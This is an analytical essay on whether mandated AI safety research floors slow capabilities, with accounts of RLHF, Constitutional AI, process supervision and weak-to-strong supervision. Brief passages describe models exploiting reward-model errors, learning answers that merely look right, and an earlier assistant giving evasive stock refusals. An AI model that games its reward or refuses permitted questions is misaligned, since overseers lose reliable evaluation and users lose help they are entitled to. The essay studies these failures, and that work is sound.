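# Capability spillovers from mandated AI safety research, and how far they offset its cost

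## How a safety floor would slow AI, and how a spillover weakens it

A safety floor is a rule that requires AI companies to put at least a set share of their research resources into safety. Those resources can be staff, money or compute, which is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, for example by testing for dangerous abilities or building tools for looking inside a model. Capabilities research aims to widen what AI systems can do across tasks in general. Both use the same chips and largely the same people, so a rule that mentions only safety also limits the resources a company can put into capabilities.

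The best-known call for such a share came in October 2023, a week before the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors asked major technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal counted three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate among the authors. They argued that safety research needed this funding because, without progress on safety, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept more risk.

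Companies have made such promises too. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. Detailed proposals for compute floors followed in 2026. For instance, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, proposes a minimum of about 25 percent of compute for safety research and credits the idea to the safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

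### The basic accounting

Gan models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. In his reference case, he assumes shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. For comparison, he cites Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. Because the shares must sum to 100 percent, any increase in safety's share has to come from the other two uses.

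A spillover is progress in capabilities caused by work done for safety; much of the literature says "capabilities externality" instead. The spillover rate, *r*, is the capabilities work that one unit of safety work is worth. At a rate of 0.2, five units of safety work advance capabilities as much as one unit of capabilities work. The total is then:

capabilities effort = capabilities work + *r* × safety work

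If a company divides 100 units of compute in Gan's proportions, it spends 50 on capabilities and 5 on safety. A floor of 25 units makes it move 20 more to safety, and we assume it takes them all from capabilities. At a spillover rate *r* of 0.2, its capabilities effort falls from 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 51 to 30 + 0.2 × 25 = 35. The net cut is 16 units rather than 20, and the 4-unit difference is the offset, the part of the lost capabilities progress that spillovers restore. If the company moves *M* units, the offset is *rM* and the net cut is (1 − *r*)*M*. At a rate of 1 the floor doesn't slow capabilities, and at any higher rate it speeds them up. The 0.2 rate is illustrative, though the AI Futures Project assumes the same rate for its own floor.

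All this assumes that the compute moved to safety comes from capabilities research. If the company instead takes the 20 units from the compute that serves its customers, capabilities work stays at 50 and effort rises from 51 to 55, so the floor speeds up capabilities. A floor slows capabilities only when the share of the moved compute that comes from capabilities research is larger than *r*. Gan finds that every capability still arrives on its original date when the compute for safety work comes from serving customers, but that result assumes no spillover.

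In Gan's baseline, the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving the research share slows research to about 71 percent of its previous pace, rather than half. The resulting delay depends on how fast the company's total compute is growing. Gan's scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top human experts, with compute doubling every six months. Halving the research share would delay that endpoint by 4.1 months, or by 7.5 months if compute didn't grow.

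Gan does not work through the example above, but his formula gives a delay of about 3.0 months without a spillover, and about 2.2 months if the returned units count as research compute. A spillover rate of 0.2 therefore removes more than a quarter of the delay, although it returns only a fifth of the compute. This is because of diminishing returns. The returned units go to a research programme that has just lost compute, where each unit contributes more. The square root is an assumption, and Gan also tries other values, but any curve with diminishing returns makes spillovers matter somewhat more than the simple accounting implies.

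### Where the loss comes back

Some spillover is incidental, as when a team trying to make a model safer finds something that also makes it more capable. This would happen even in a company that obeyed the floor in good faith.

Many different projects will count towards any floor, and a company can steer by deliberately choosing the ones that most help its products or models, which raises the spillover rate. Relabelling means reporting as safety work what the company was already doing or would have done anyway. It reduces the other term in the formula, the number of units that really move. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find the boundary between safety and capabilities research very hard to police, because companies know more than their regulators and most research will probably mix the two. That leaves room for both steering and relabelling.

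The table continues the example with invented numbers. Steering raises the rate on the moved compute to 0.5, and relabelling accounts for 8 of the 20 units.

| Case | Units really moved | Spillover rate | Units given back | Net cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Incidental spillover | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 16 |
| With steering | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| With steering and relabelling | 12 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

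A regulator who had only the company's own accounts would see 20 new units of safety work in every row, but the remedies differ. Better bookkeeping can catch relabelling. Steering breaks no rule, so limiting it takes a narrower definition of what counts as safety work, or some way of removing the reward for it. A regulator could get rid of incidental spillover only by excluding safety work that may be among the most useful.

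Safety research spills over into capabilities through two channels. In the direct one, safety work produces methods and tools that help researchers build a better model. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use truthfulness as an example. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest about what it holds to be true. Work on accuracy plainly advances general capabilities, and they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

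The indirect channel works through the market. A model that makes fewer embarrassing mistakes is easier to sell, and the company can use the resulting revenue and investment to buy more chips. This raises total compute but leaves *r* unchanged. Suppose a safer product lets the company grow from 100 units of compute to 110. If capabilities research keeps its 30 percent share, it goes from 30 units to 33. Safety research also gains, because the floor entitles it to a quarter of the added compute.

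This second channel is slower and much harder to measure. Gan reports one leading company's statement that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it, so extra revenue takes time to become extra research. His model omits this effect because it assumes that total compute grows along a fixed path regardless of the rule. The model therefore overestimates the delay if safer products bring in more revenue.

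### What would have happened anyway

A spillover matters only to the extent that it makes an advance arrive sooner. Suppose a safety team finds a training method in January that a capabilities team, at the same company or a rival, would have found in March. The spillover is two months' earlier use of that method, however valuable the method is.

People disagree about whether small advances of this kind grow into large ones. In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defenders of the essay argued that effects compound. If a discovery draws in another $2 billion of investment and that sum grows by 20 percent a year, the difference after ten years is far more than $2 billion. A critic replied that compounding adds nothing to the calculation if capabilities grow exponentially, because an advance brings later progress forward only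 by the time the rest of the field would have taken to make it. If capabilities grow at rate *k*, a sudden jump by a factor *g* brings every later milestone forward by ln(*g*)/*k*, whether the jump comes early or late, so a doubling saves one doubling time.

The critic seems right about direct spillovers, and the argument doesn't require growth to be exponential. Whenever the pace of progress depends only on the level already reached, skipping a stretch saves exactly the time that stretch would have taken. The investment example differs because new money changes the growth rate itself. It belongs to the indirect channel, which needs its own estimate.

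Even direct spillovers are hard to estimate. One example from the same discussion is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to the essay, the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon, and companies trained models to use it only once it was widely known. The essay claimed that this delay drastically slowed progress, but one reader asked what reason there was to think so. Still, the case suggests that a rival would not necessarily have found a simple idea within weeks.

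Anyone designing a floor needs to forecast the spillover rate, and past safety work may be a poor guide because people chose to do it without a mandate. In the example above, safety grows from 5 units to 25, so the forecast should be of the rate on the added 20. That rate could be higher than the historical average, because a company under a mandate has a reason to steer the required work toward capabilities, and the staff it moves from capabilities research will bring their old interests with them. It could also be lower, because companies already had every reason to do the most profitable safety work, and what remains for the floor to fund may be less profitable. The historical average can also depend heavily on a single method. One that spread through the whole industry, such as training on human feedback, can affect the average more than a hundred papers that changed nothing, and researchers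 still dispute that method's effect on capabilities.

### Defect or benefit

Whether the offset is bad depends on what the floor is for. If the aim is delay, the offset is a defect, and making up for it requires moving more research. A net cut of 20 units requires moving 20/(1 − *r*) units, where *r* is the spillover rate. That is 25 units at a rate of 0.2 and 40 at a rate of 0.5. In Gan's reference case, moving 40 units would take four-fifths of all capabilities research.

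The offset is welcome to someone who wants more safety research at low cost, because each unit that comes back makes the rule cheaper for the company and its customers, and so politically easier to accept. When the call for one-third appeared, Insurance Journal reported companies' complaints about high compliance costs. In Gan's model, a safety rule with spillovers causes less delay and costs customers less, and a regulator who knew this in advance would use the slack to require still more safety work.

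Delay can also affect safety, however. Gan compares taking a unit of safety compute from capabilities research with taking it from customers. In his baseline, which leaves out spillovers, taking it from capabilities research cuts the accumulated risk of catastrophe by 25 percent more, because slower progress gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability arrives. But slower progress also means more months spent at each dangerous level. If safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as he assumes, that exposure outweighs the extra learning, and taking the compute from customers reduces risk more. His risk figures come from an assumed scenario, so the direction of the argument deserves more weight than the percentages. It suggests that the harm done by an offset depends partly on how productive the safety research is.

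Differential progress, or differential technological development, is an older idea meant to avoid choosing between the two camps. It means advancing protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika turned it into practical advice that researchers should improve safety relative to capabilities, and that the more cautious among them should avoid advancing general capabilities at all. They ask researchers to measure both the gain on the safety goal and the change in something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Their example is anomaly detection, which lets a system flag inputs unlike anything it has seen. More accurate image models tend to be better at it anyway, so a gain that comes only from accuracy makes a model no safer than it would have been by default. Some methods, though, improve detection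 without much change in accuracy.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems don't require more capable models, and that the rest of the field will develop those models anyway. This answer is persuasive for an individual choosing a project, but it is weaker as a guide to a safety floor, because the ratio of safety gain to spillover ignores scale. A small safety gain with no spillover scores better than one ten times larger with a slight spillover, yet the larger gain may well be the better use of compute the law has already set aside. Their two measurements also miss the indirect channel, since a test of image recognition does not measure sales.

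The advice at least gives a way to sort projects before counting them towards a floor. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider one popular line of work a likely source of spillover. They warn that training language models on user preferences across tasks such as summarising and writing code can amount to making them more intelligent in general, because users prefer smarter models.

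## Training on human feedback: the best-known spillover

The training on user preferences that worried Hendrycks and Mazeika is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI worked on it between 2017 and 2020, and by the end of 2022 the company had used it to train ChatGPT. RLHF is the usual example in arguments about spillovers, and one of the few where people on both sides have estimated the size of the effect.

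### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it do what a user asks. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which did write the story.

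About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on some 13,000 such prompts to imitate them. The model then produced four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this method uses a contractor's time efficiently.

A second model, the reward model, then learned from the rankings to give any answer a score. The training fits the scores so that the gap between two of them predicts which answer a person would choose:

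probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means that about 73 percent of people would prefer A.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't rate these answers, so rankings on 33,000 prompts can guide training on as many answers as the company can afford to generate. But the reward model is an imperfect copy of the contractors' preferences, and a model trained hard against it will exploit its mistakes. OpenAI's team therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version trained on demonstrations.

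### From safety project to product

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, first wrote about the approach in 2015 and took it up when he started full time at OpenAI in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with AI assistance, and train it to favor the actions they rated highly. He also expected problems with simple versions, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of complicated actions and a model might behave well only until it could do serious harm. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could move on to fixing these problems, for example by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

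By Paul Christiano's account, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 objected that human judgments were too expensive to train on. He considered simulating the feedback with an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people. The first applications, according to Ouyang and colleagues, were simple simulated robots and Atari games. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language-model project in 2019. After Irving left, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of its members began to apply it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

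The method moved from safety research into product work over several years, without anyone having to disguise one as the other. A regulator would have struggled to name the year it stopped being safety research. InstructGPT was both. OpenAI's alignment team built it, mostly from prompts that customers had typed into an OpenAI test page. When contractors rated responses to potentially harmful requests for training, they put helpfulness first, although truthfulness and harmlessness took priority in the final evaluation.

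### What the 2022 experiments measured

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, from 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 175 billion. Contractors preferred the smallest model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

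Ouyang and colleagues report that the final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. The researchers concluded that, for OpenAI's customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was then more cost-effective than training a larger model.

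Taken at face value, this measure of contractors' preferences among answers to customers' prompts would imply an enormous spillover rate, while standard tests can suggest a slightly negative one. The first version of the training made the model worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss of performance from the safety method an alignment tax. They recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary internet text back into the reinforcement learning. Sentence completion then rose above GPT-3's level, but translation and two reading tests stayed below it.

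InstructGPT's safety gains were also uneven. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, it made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. Much of what the training had improved was how well the model followed instructions, so its toxicity depended on the prompt. It wrote about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that request, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text.

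A month later, Anthropic published its own results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Bai and colleagues collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harm, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on both, and averaged their accuracy over seven standard tests. Small models scored much worse after the training. Models of 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better than versions without feedback training when the prompt had no worked examples, and equally well when it included a few. The training also improved the programming of models that had already trained on code, though none of the feedback was about code. The effect on capabilities can thus change from a loss to a gain as models grow, and Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research done only on small models could mislead.

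Anthropic's researchers asked whether alignment training compromises capabilities and answered with an "almost-categorical no". That may be too strong, given that OpenAI found losses in an InstructGPT model three times the size of Anthropic's. The two teams mostly used different tests, and Anthropic's seven did not include translation or the reading tests on which InstructGPT's losses persisted.

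The training seems to have improved the model's understanding of requests more than its knowledge or reasoning. Better knowledge or reasoning would probably have helped with both cold questions and worked examples, but the gain vanished once the prompt showed what was wanted. OpenAI's team noticed the same thing with programming. GPT-3 could answer questions about code, but only with more careful prompting. Most of the ability was already there, and RLHF made it easy to use. Much of the spillover therefore comes through the indirect channel, because a more usable model sells better, although researchers who use the model in their own work benefit directly.

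### The argument over ChatGPT

Christiano defended his work on RLHF soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, writing that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes this passage and criticizes it. He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He added that safety researchers were a small group who were not trying to speed anything up.

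He later estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that his work on RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He guessed that it sped progress up by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. They cover only his own contribution, and the total for RLHF would include everyone else who worked on it.

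Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had objected to the original post before Christiano added this number. He thought RLHF had mattered a great deal commercially, because ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect on capabilities research was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of investment. He gave RLHF most of the credit because he thought it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

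Christiano first disputed the last step. The underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that ordinary users could easily try, whereas the earlier models had mainly served developers. In his view, people had not noticed how good language models had become, and they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought a ChatGPT trained by imitation on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

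Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than it had seemed. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that and guessed that it would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka thought each new dollar would be three to five times as harmful as most AI investment because it would go more directly into general AI, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

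Another participant objected that the investment totals were inflated. If four big companies each spent $50 billion, the money would pay for about 55,000 new employees at each, when none had more than about 200,000 in total. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion as a plausible share of the total investment, so a smaller total would shrink both numbers and leave the percentage roughly unchanged. The conversion from percentages into weeks is less well supported, because neither man gave a model for it.

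These estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole, including its free website. Estimating RLHF's share requires knowing how well the next-best training method would have done. If Habryka is right that RLHF accounts for at least half the effect, his range implies a month or two for RLHF. Christiano's view implies a small fraction of his one to four weeks.

### How good was the substitute?

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report that contractors preferred InstructGPT 73 percent of the time over a version of the large model trained only on demonstrations. That clear preference is hard to reconcile with the claim that demonstrations alone work "nearly as well". Still, the comparison somewhat favours RLHF, because InstructGPT was trained on all the rankings as well as the demonstrations, whereas a company that had never heard of RLHF would have spent the ranking budget on more demonstrations.

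Participants in the exchange also compared two later OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons with real but modest differences. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so even this comparison is an imperfect test. The substitute, imitation, also borrowed from RLHF because it relied on people rating the model's outputs, so some of it might not have existed without the safety team's work.

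In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka treated this as a natural experiment, and the result looked commercially unusable to him. Christiano answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Since the training method was a guess, the episode is weak evidence for either side.

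I think the most useful suggestion from the same discussion is that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones, which largely determine whether companies release a product. Habryka noted that earlier chatbots had failed because they said offensive or controversial things. If this is right, RLHF sped up AI by making chatbots safe enough to sell. Narrowing the definition of safety work would not remove such a spillover, because the same improvement provides both the safety benefit and the commercial one.

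### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano thought that his team had developed RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done so once it did. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman had safety motives too, and wanted to see an RLHF team at a company with no ties to this circle of people. He didn't count Anthropic, because much of its staff had come from OpenAI.

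*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the general form of the argument. It argues that markets become efficient when many well-informed people compete hard, but before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning, and they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to the others for years.

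The related-work sections of the two 2022 papers contain some evidence on this. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier projects that had used human feedback as a reward for translation, dialogue and story-writing. Bai and colleagues note that Google had trained LaMDA, a chatbot somewhat larger than Anthropic's models, on human ratings but without reinforcement learning. Other researchers had published FLAN and T0, collections of existing language tasks with written instructions attached, to teach models to follow instructions. These worked less well than human feedback. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on each collection, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 78 percent of the time over the FLAN version's and 79 percent over the T0 version's. But several groups were clearly working on the same problem by 2021. My guess, which can't be tested, is that the safety team brought the method forward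 by a year or two, and that the industry would have had a cruder version in the meantime.

Conjecture made two further arguments. The first was that small early gains compound. This fails for direct spillovers, for the reason given earlier. A reader commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* added that the "small" early gain in the essay's graph amounted to a third to a half of all the time remaining before catastrophe. Conjecture's second argument was that if every safety researcher excuses a small acceleration, the accelerations add up. That is true, so the number to look for is the total across all safety research.

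One critic argued that if someone else would soon have invented RLHF, then inventing it early did little for safety either. Christiano replied that in most of science, the main effect of any work is to make things happen sooner, and that starting early on RLHF let researchers start early on the harder problems that follow it. He conceded that they started earlier than necessary. He had expected methods such as debate to begin working on fairly small models, but underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred, and most of the follow-up work went poorly with GPT-3.

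A spillover of this kind may also be smaller than it looks. If a model has abilities that nobody has learned to draw out, people will underestimate AI and invest less until they discover those abilities, then catch up abruptly. Christiano thinks avoiding RLHF would have built up an overhang of such abilities, so much of the time gained would have been lost later. Conjecture replied that drawing out hidden abilities *is* capabilities progress, which seems right but doesn't settle how much of the acceleration lasts. One commenter guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today brings the end point forward by half a year, because chips and training budgets grow at their own pace. On that guess, half of the acceleration from a spillover like RLHF's fades. The guess works less well for ChatGPT, because its main effect was on training budgets.

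### From one method to all safety research

Christiano has also estimated the total spillover from safety research. If 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillovers, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He reasons that an extra 10 percent of researchers working on capabilities would add perhaps 3 percent to the pace, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. Safety researchers would add less, since they have a different goal. He offered this as a rough starting point that the facts of a particular case could overturn.

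One respondent cited Christiano's own early work on human feedback as a valuable idea from a safety researcher, and thought that safety researchers had an unusually large share of such ideas. Christiano didn't accept that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a clever idea. He described it as picking the thing you care about and optimising for it with a big model. In his view, the field's persistent mistake was to prefer clever ideas to spending more money on bigger models, and safety-minded people had accelerated AI mostly by correcting that mistake sooner, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. They did that deliberately to advance capabilities, so it isn't a spillover from safety work. Critics who attribute the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic to the safety community arrive at a far larger acceleration, but a safety floor doesn't fund the founding of companies.

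The "under 1 percent" figure is about people and overall progress, so anyone using it for a compute floor would need to convert it first. A commenter in the *Don't accelerate* discussion guessed that the spillover rate was 10 percent, but thought many safety researchers would say 100 percent, and 1,000 percent for good alignment work. I find 1,000 percent hard to believe as an average, though it isn't absurd for RLHF, judged by its effect on sales.

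### Extra work, or what companies do anyway?

Reinforcement learning has changed since this argument was made. A computer can often check whether an answer in mathematics or programming is right, and since late 2024 developers have moved much of their reinforcement learning to such tasks, without human ratings. They still use human preferences for tasks that a program can't check. For R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used automatic checks for mathematics and code, and reward models trained on preferences for open-ended requests. Such requests are a large part of what people ask of chatbots. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of prompts from OpenAI's customers in 2022, compared with about 18 percent for classification and question answering.

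Further preference training probably has a smaller direct spillover than earlier preference training did. The easy gain, getting a model to follow instructions at all, came years ago, and gains in reasoning now depend more on training on checked answers. That training uses much the same methods as RLHF, so a safety research floor that counted "reinforcement learning" or "post-training" as safety work would include some of the most important capabilities research.

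Ordinary RLHF shouldn't count either, if the floor is meant to change anything. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was little reason to deploy a model without alignment training, because the trained one is easier to use. A company will therefore pay for this training whether or not a rule requires it. If the rule lets the company count it, the company is relabelling spending it would have made anyway, like the 8 units in the earlier example, and the training's spillover rate doesn't affect what the floor achieves.

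Splitting this work between safety and product is harder than excluding all of it. Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness ratings separately, so an auditor could count the cost of the harmlessness ratings. The compute is harder to divide. Reward models that Anthropic trained mainly on one kind of rating did much worse than chance on the other, so the company trained them on a mixture, and the reinforcement learning that follows serves both aims. Any division of those chip-hours would therefore be an accounting convention.

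Christiano wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, and he does not assume that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. The projects he favours include training for situations where even very rare failures matter, and getting correct answers from AI systems when human overseers can't easily tell whether an answer is right. Companies have weaker commercial reasons to do some of this work, so a mandated floor might increase how much gets done. He expects such work to keep making AI systems more useful in practice, and to attract the same objections as RLHF did.

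## Oversight research: AI feedback, step-by-step grading and automated researchers

RLHF depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is fairly easy for a short story but much harder for a long proof. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. A contractor who can't find the mistakes will reward answers that merely look right, and the model will learn to produce those. Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight. Christiano had this kind of work in mind when he asked for correct answers from AI systems that people can't easily check.

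Most remedies try to build a better judge, often with the help of another AI system. This is a problem for a safety floor because a company needs the same kind of judge to build a better product. In RLHF the reward model is the judge, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that the resulting system is "only as reliable as the reward model itself". A company with a better judge can have its model write many answers and keep the one the judge ranks highest, or it can use the judge's scores as the reward in training. It can do either with questions unrelated to safety.

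### A model's judgement in place of human labels

Anthropic built a judge of this kind in 2022. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human ratings for helpfulness but took all its ratings of harm from a language model guided by 16 short written principles. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

In the first stage of training, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating this four times for each prompt. A second model was trained on the rewrites and then wrote pairs of answers, and a feedback model picked the less harmful answer in each pair. The rest was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on 182,831 of these machine comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons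 of helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human ratings of both qualities. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned to dodge sensitive questions with stock refusals because contractors had rewarded evasion. The new one almost always explained its objections. For the comparison, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a non-evasive answer when two were equally harmless, which is a little unfair to the older models because they were trained on ratings collected before that instruction. Models trained for too long with the new method became harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts.

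Anthropic didn't claim that any of this made its models more able, and they became slightly less helpful. The spillover is in the procedure. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and a company that changes what it wants must collect new ones. Bai and colleagues list faster experiments among their reasons for the work. The procedure also isn't specific to harm. If a developer replaces the principle about a wise and friendly person with one about clear explanations or tidy code, the same pipeline produces a reward for those.

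Safety research seems unlikely to have brought AI feedback forward by much. When Anthropic tested models on 438 pairs of answers, larger models were better at choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless one, and better still if they wrote out their reasoning first. The trend suggested that models somewhat larger than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on human ratings. The ability to judge answers therefore came mostly from capabilities research, and any company with a large enough model could have asked it to grade answers.

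### Grading the steps

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied how to train models that judge mathematical reasoning. The usual method, outcome supervision, trains the judge on whether each solution reached the right final answer, while process supervision trains it on feedback about every step. The safety argument for process supervision is that it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, whereas a model rewarded only for outcomes can learn to reach them through bad reasoning or unwanted exploits.

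The team had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a standard collection of difficult mathematics problems. People then marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The judge learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and it scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. A ten-step solution with 95 percent confidence in every step scores about 0.60. If confidence in one step drops to 10 percent, the score drops to about 0.06, and that step is the likely error.

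To compare judges, the researchers let each one choose among as many as 1,860 solutions to the same problem. The step-level judge chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8 percent, and lists step-level grading as one way to get more out of an existing model. On more than 200 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams, the step-level judge again did best, scoring 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome judge and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

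The two large judges were trained on different data, which confounded the comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models trained on the same solutions, using the large step-level judge in place of human labellers. Process supervision still performed better, partly because it caught solutions that reach the right answer by luck, which an automatic answer check marks as correct.

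Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better, and hoped that this would encourage companies to adopt it. But their experiment measured only performance, scoring each judge by the share of problems solved. The claim that the method is safer rested on argument and on an earlier experiment by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, in which step-level feedback reduced faulty reasoning behind correct answers. (Uesato's team had found no difference in final accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which Lightman's team attributed to the smaller amount of feedback.) A regulator who found this project in a company's accounts would see research motivated by safety whose measured result was a gain in capabilities.

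Later work supports that reading. Human step labels are expensive, so several groups found ways to do without them. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four such projects, among them Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. They used Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model finishes a partial solution many times and the percentage of attempts that reach the right answer becomes the label for the step. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trained judges on such percentages for programming as well as mathematics.

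The labels now record whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, without requiring a person to find it acceptable. Process supervision still helps capabilities after this change, but most of the safety argument for it no longer applies. Developers outside AI safety have also adopted the idea. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites the OpenAI result to justify a component that checks the arithmetic and citations in answers about company finances.

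Yet as far as public accounts show, step-level grading did not become the main route to better reasoning. After late 2024, developers turned to automatic answer checks, which are a form of outcome supervision. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's 2023 experiment, which tested judges only on choosing among finished solutions and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. Because of that limited design, its score of 78.2 percent on MATH is a poor guide to how far process supervision advanced the field. Process supervision may be more valuable as a reward in work that has no final answer to check.

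### Agents that do safety research

By 2026, oversight research included experiments in which AI agents carried out the research themselves. Anthropic's first large test used weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system that knows more than they do. Researchers score a method by how much of the distance between two reference points it covers:

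performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a recovery of 0.23 means the strong model scores 64.6 percent, and a recovery of 0.97 means it scores 79.4 percent.

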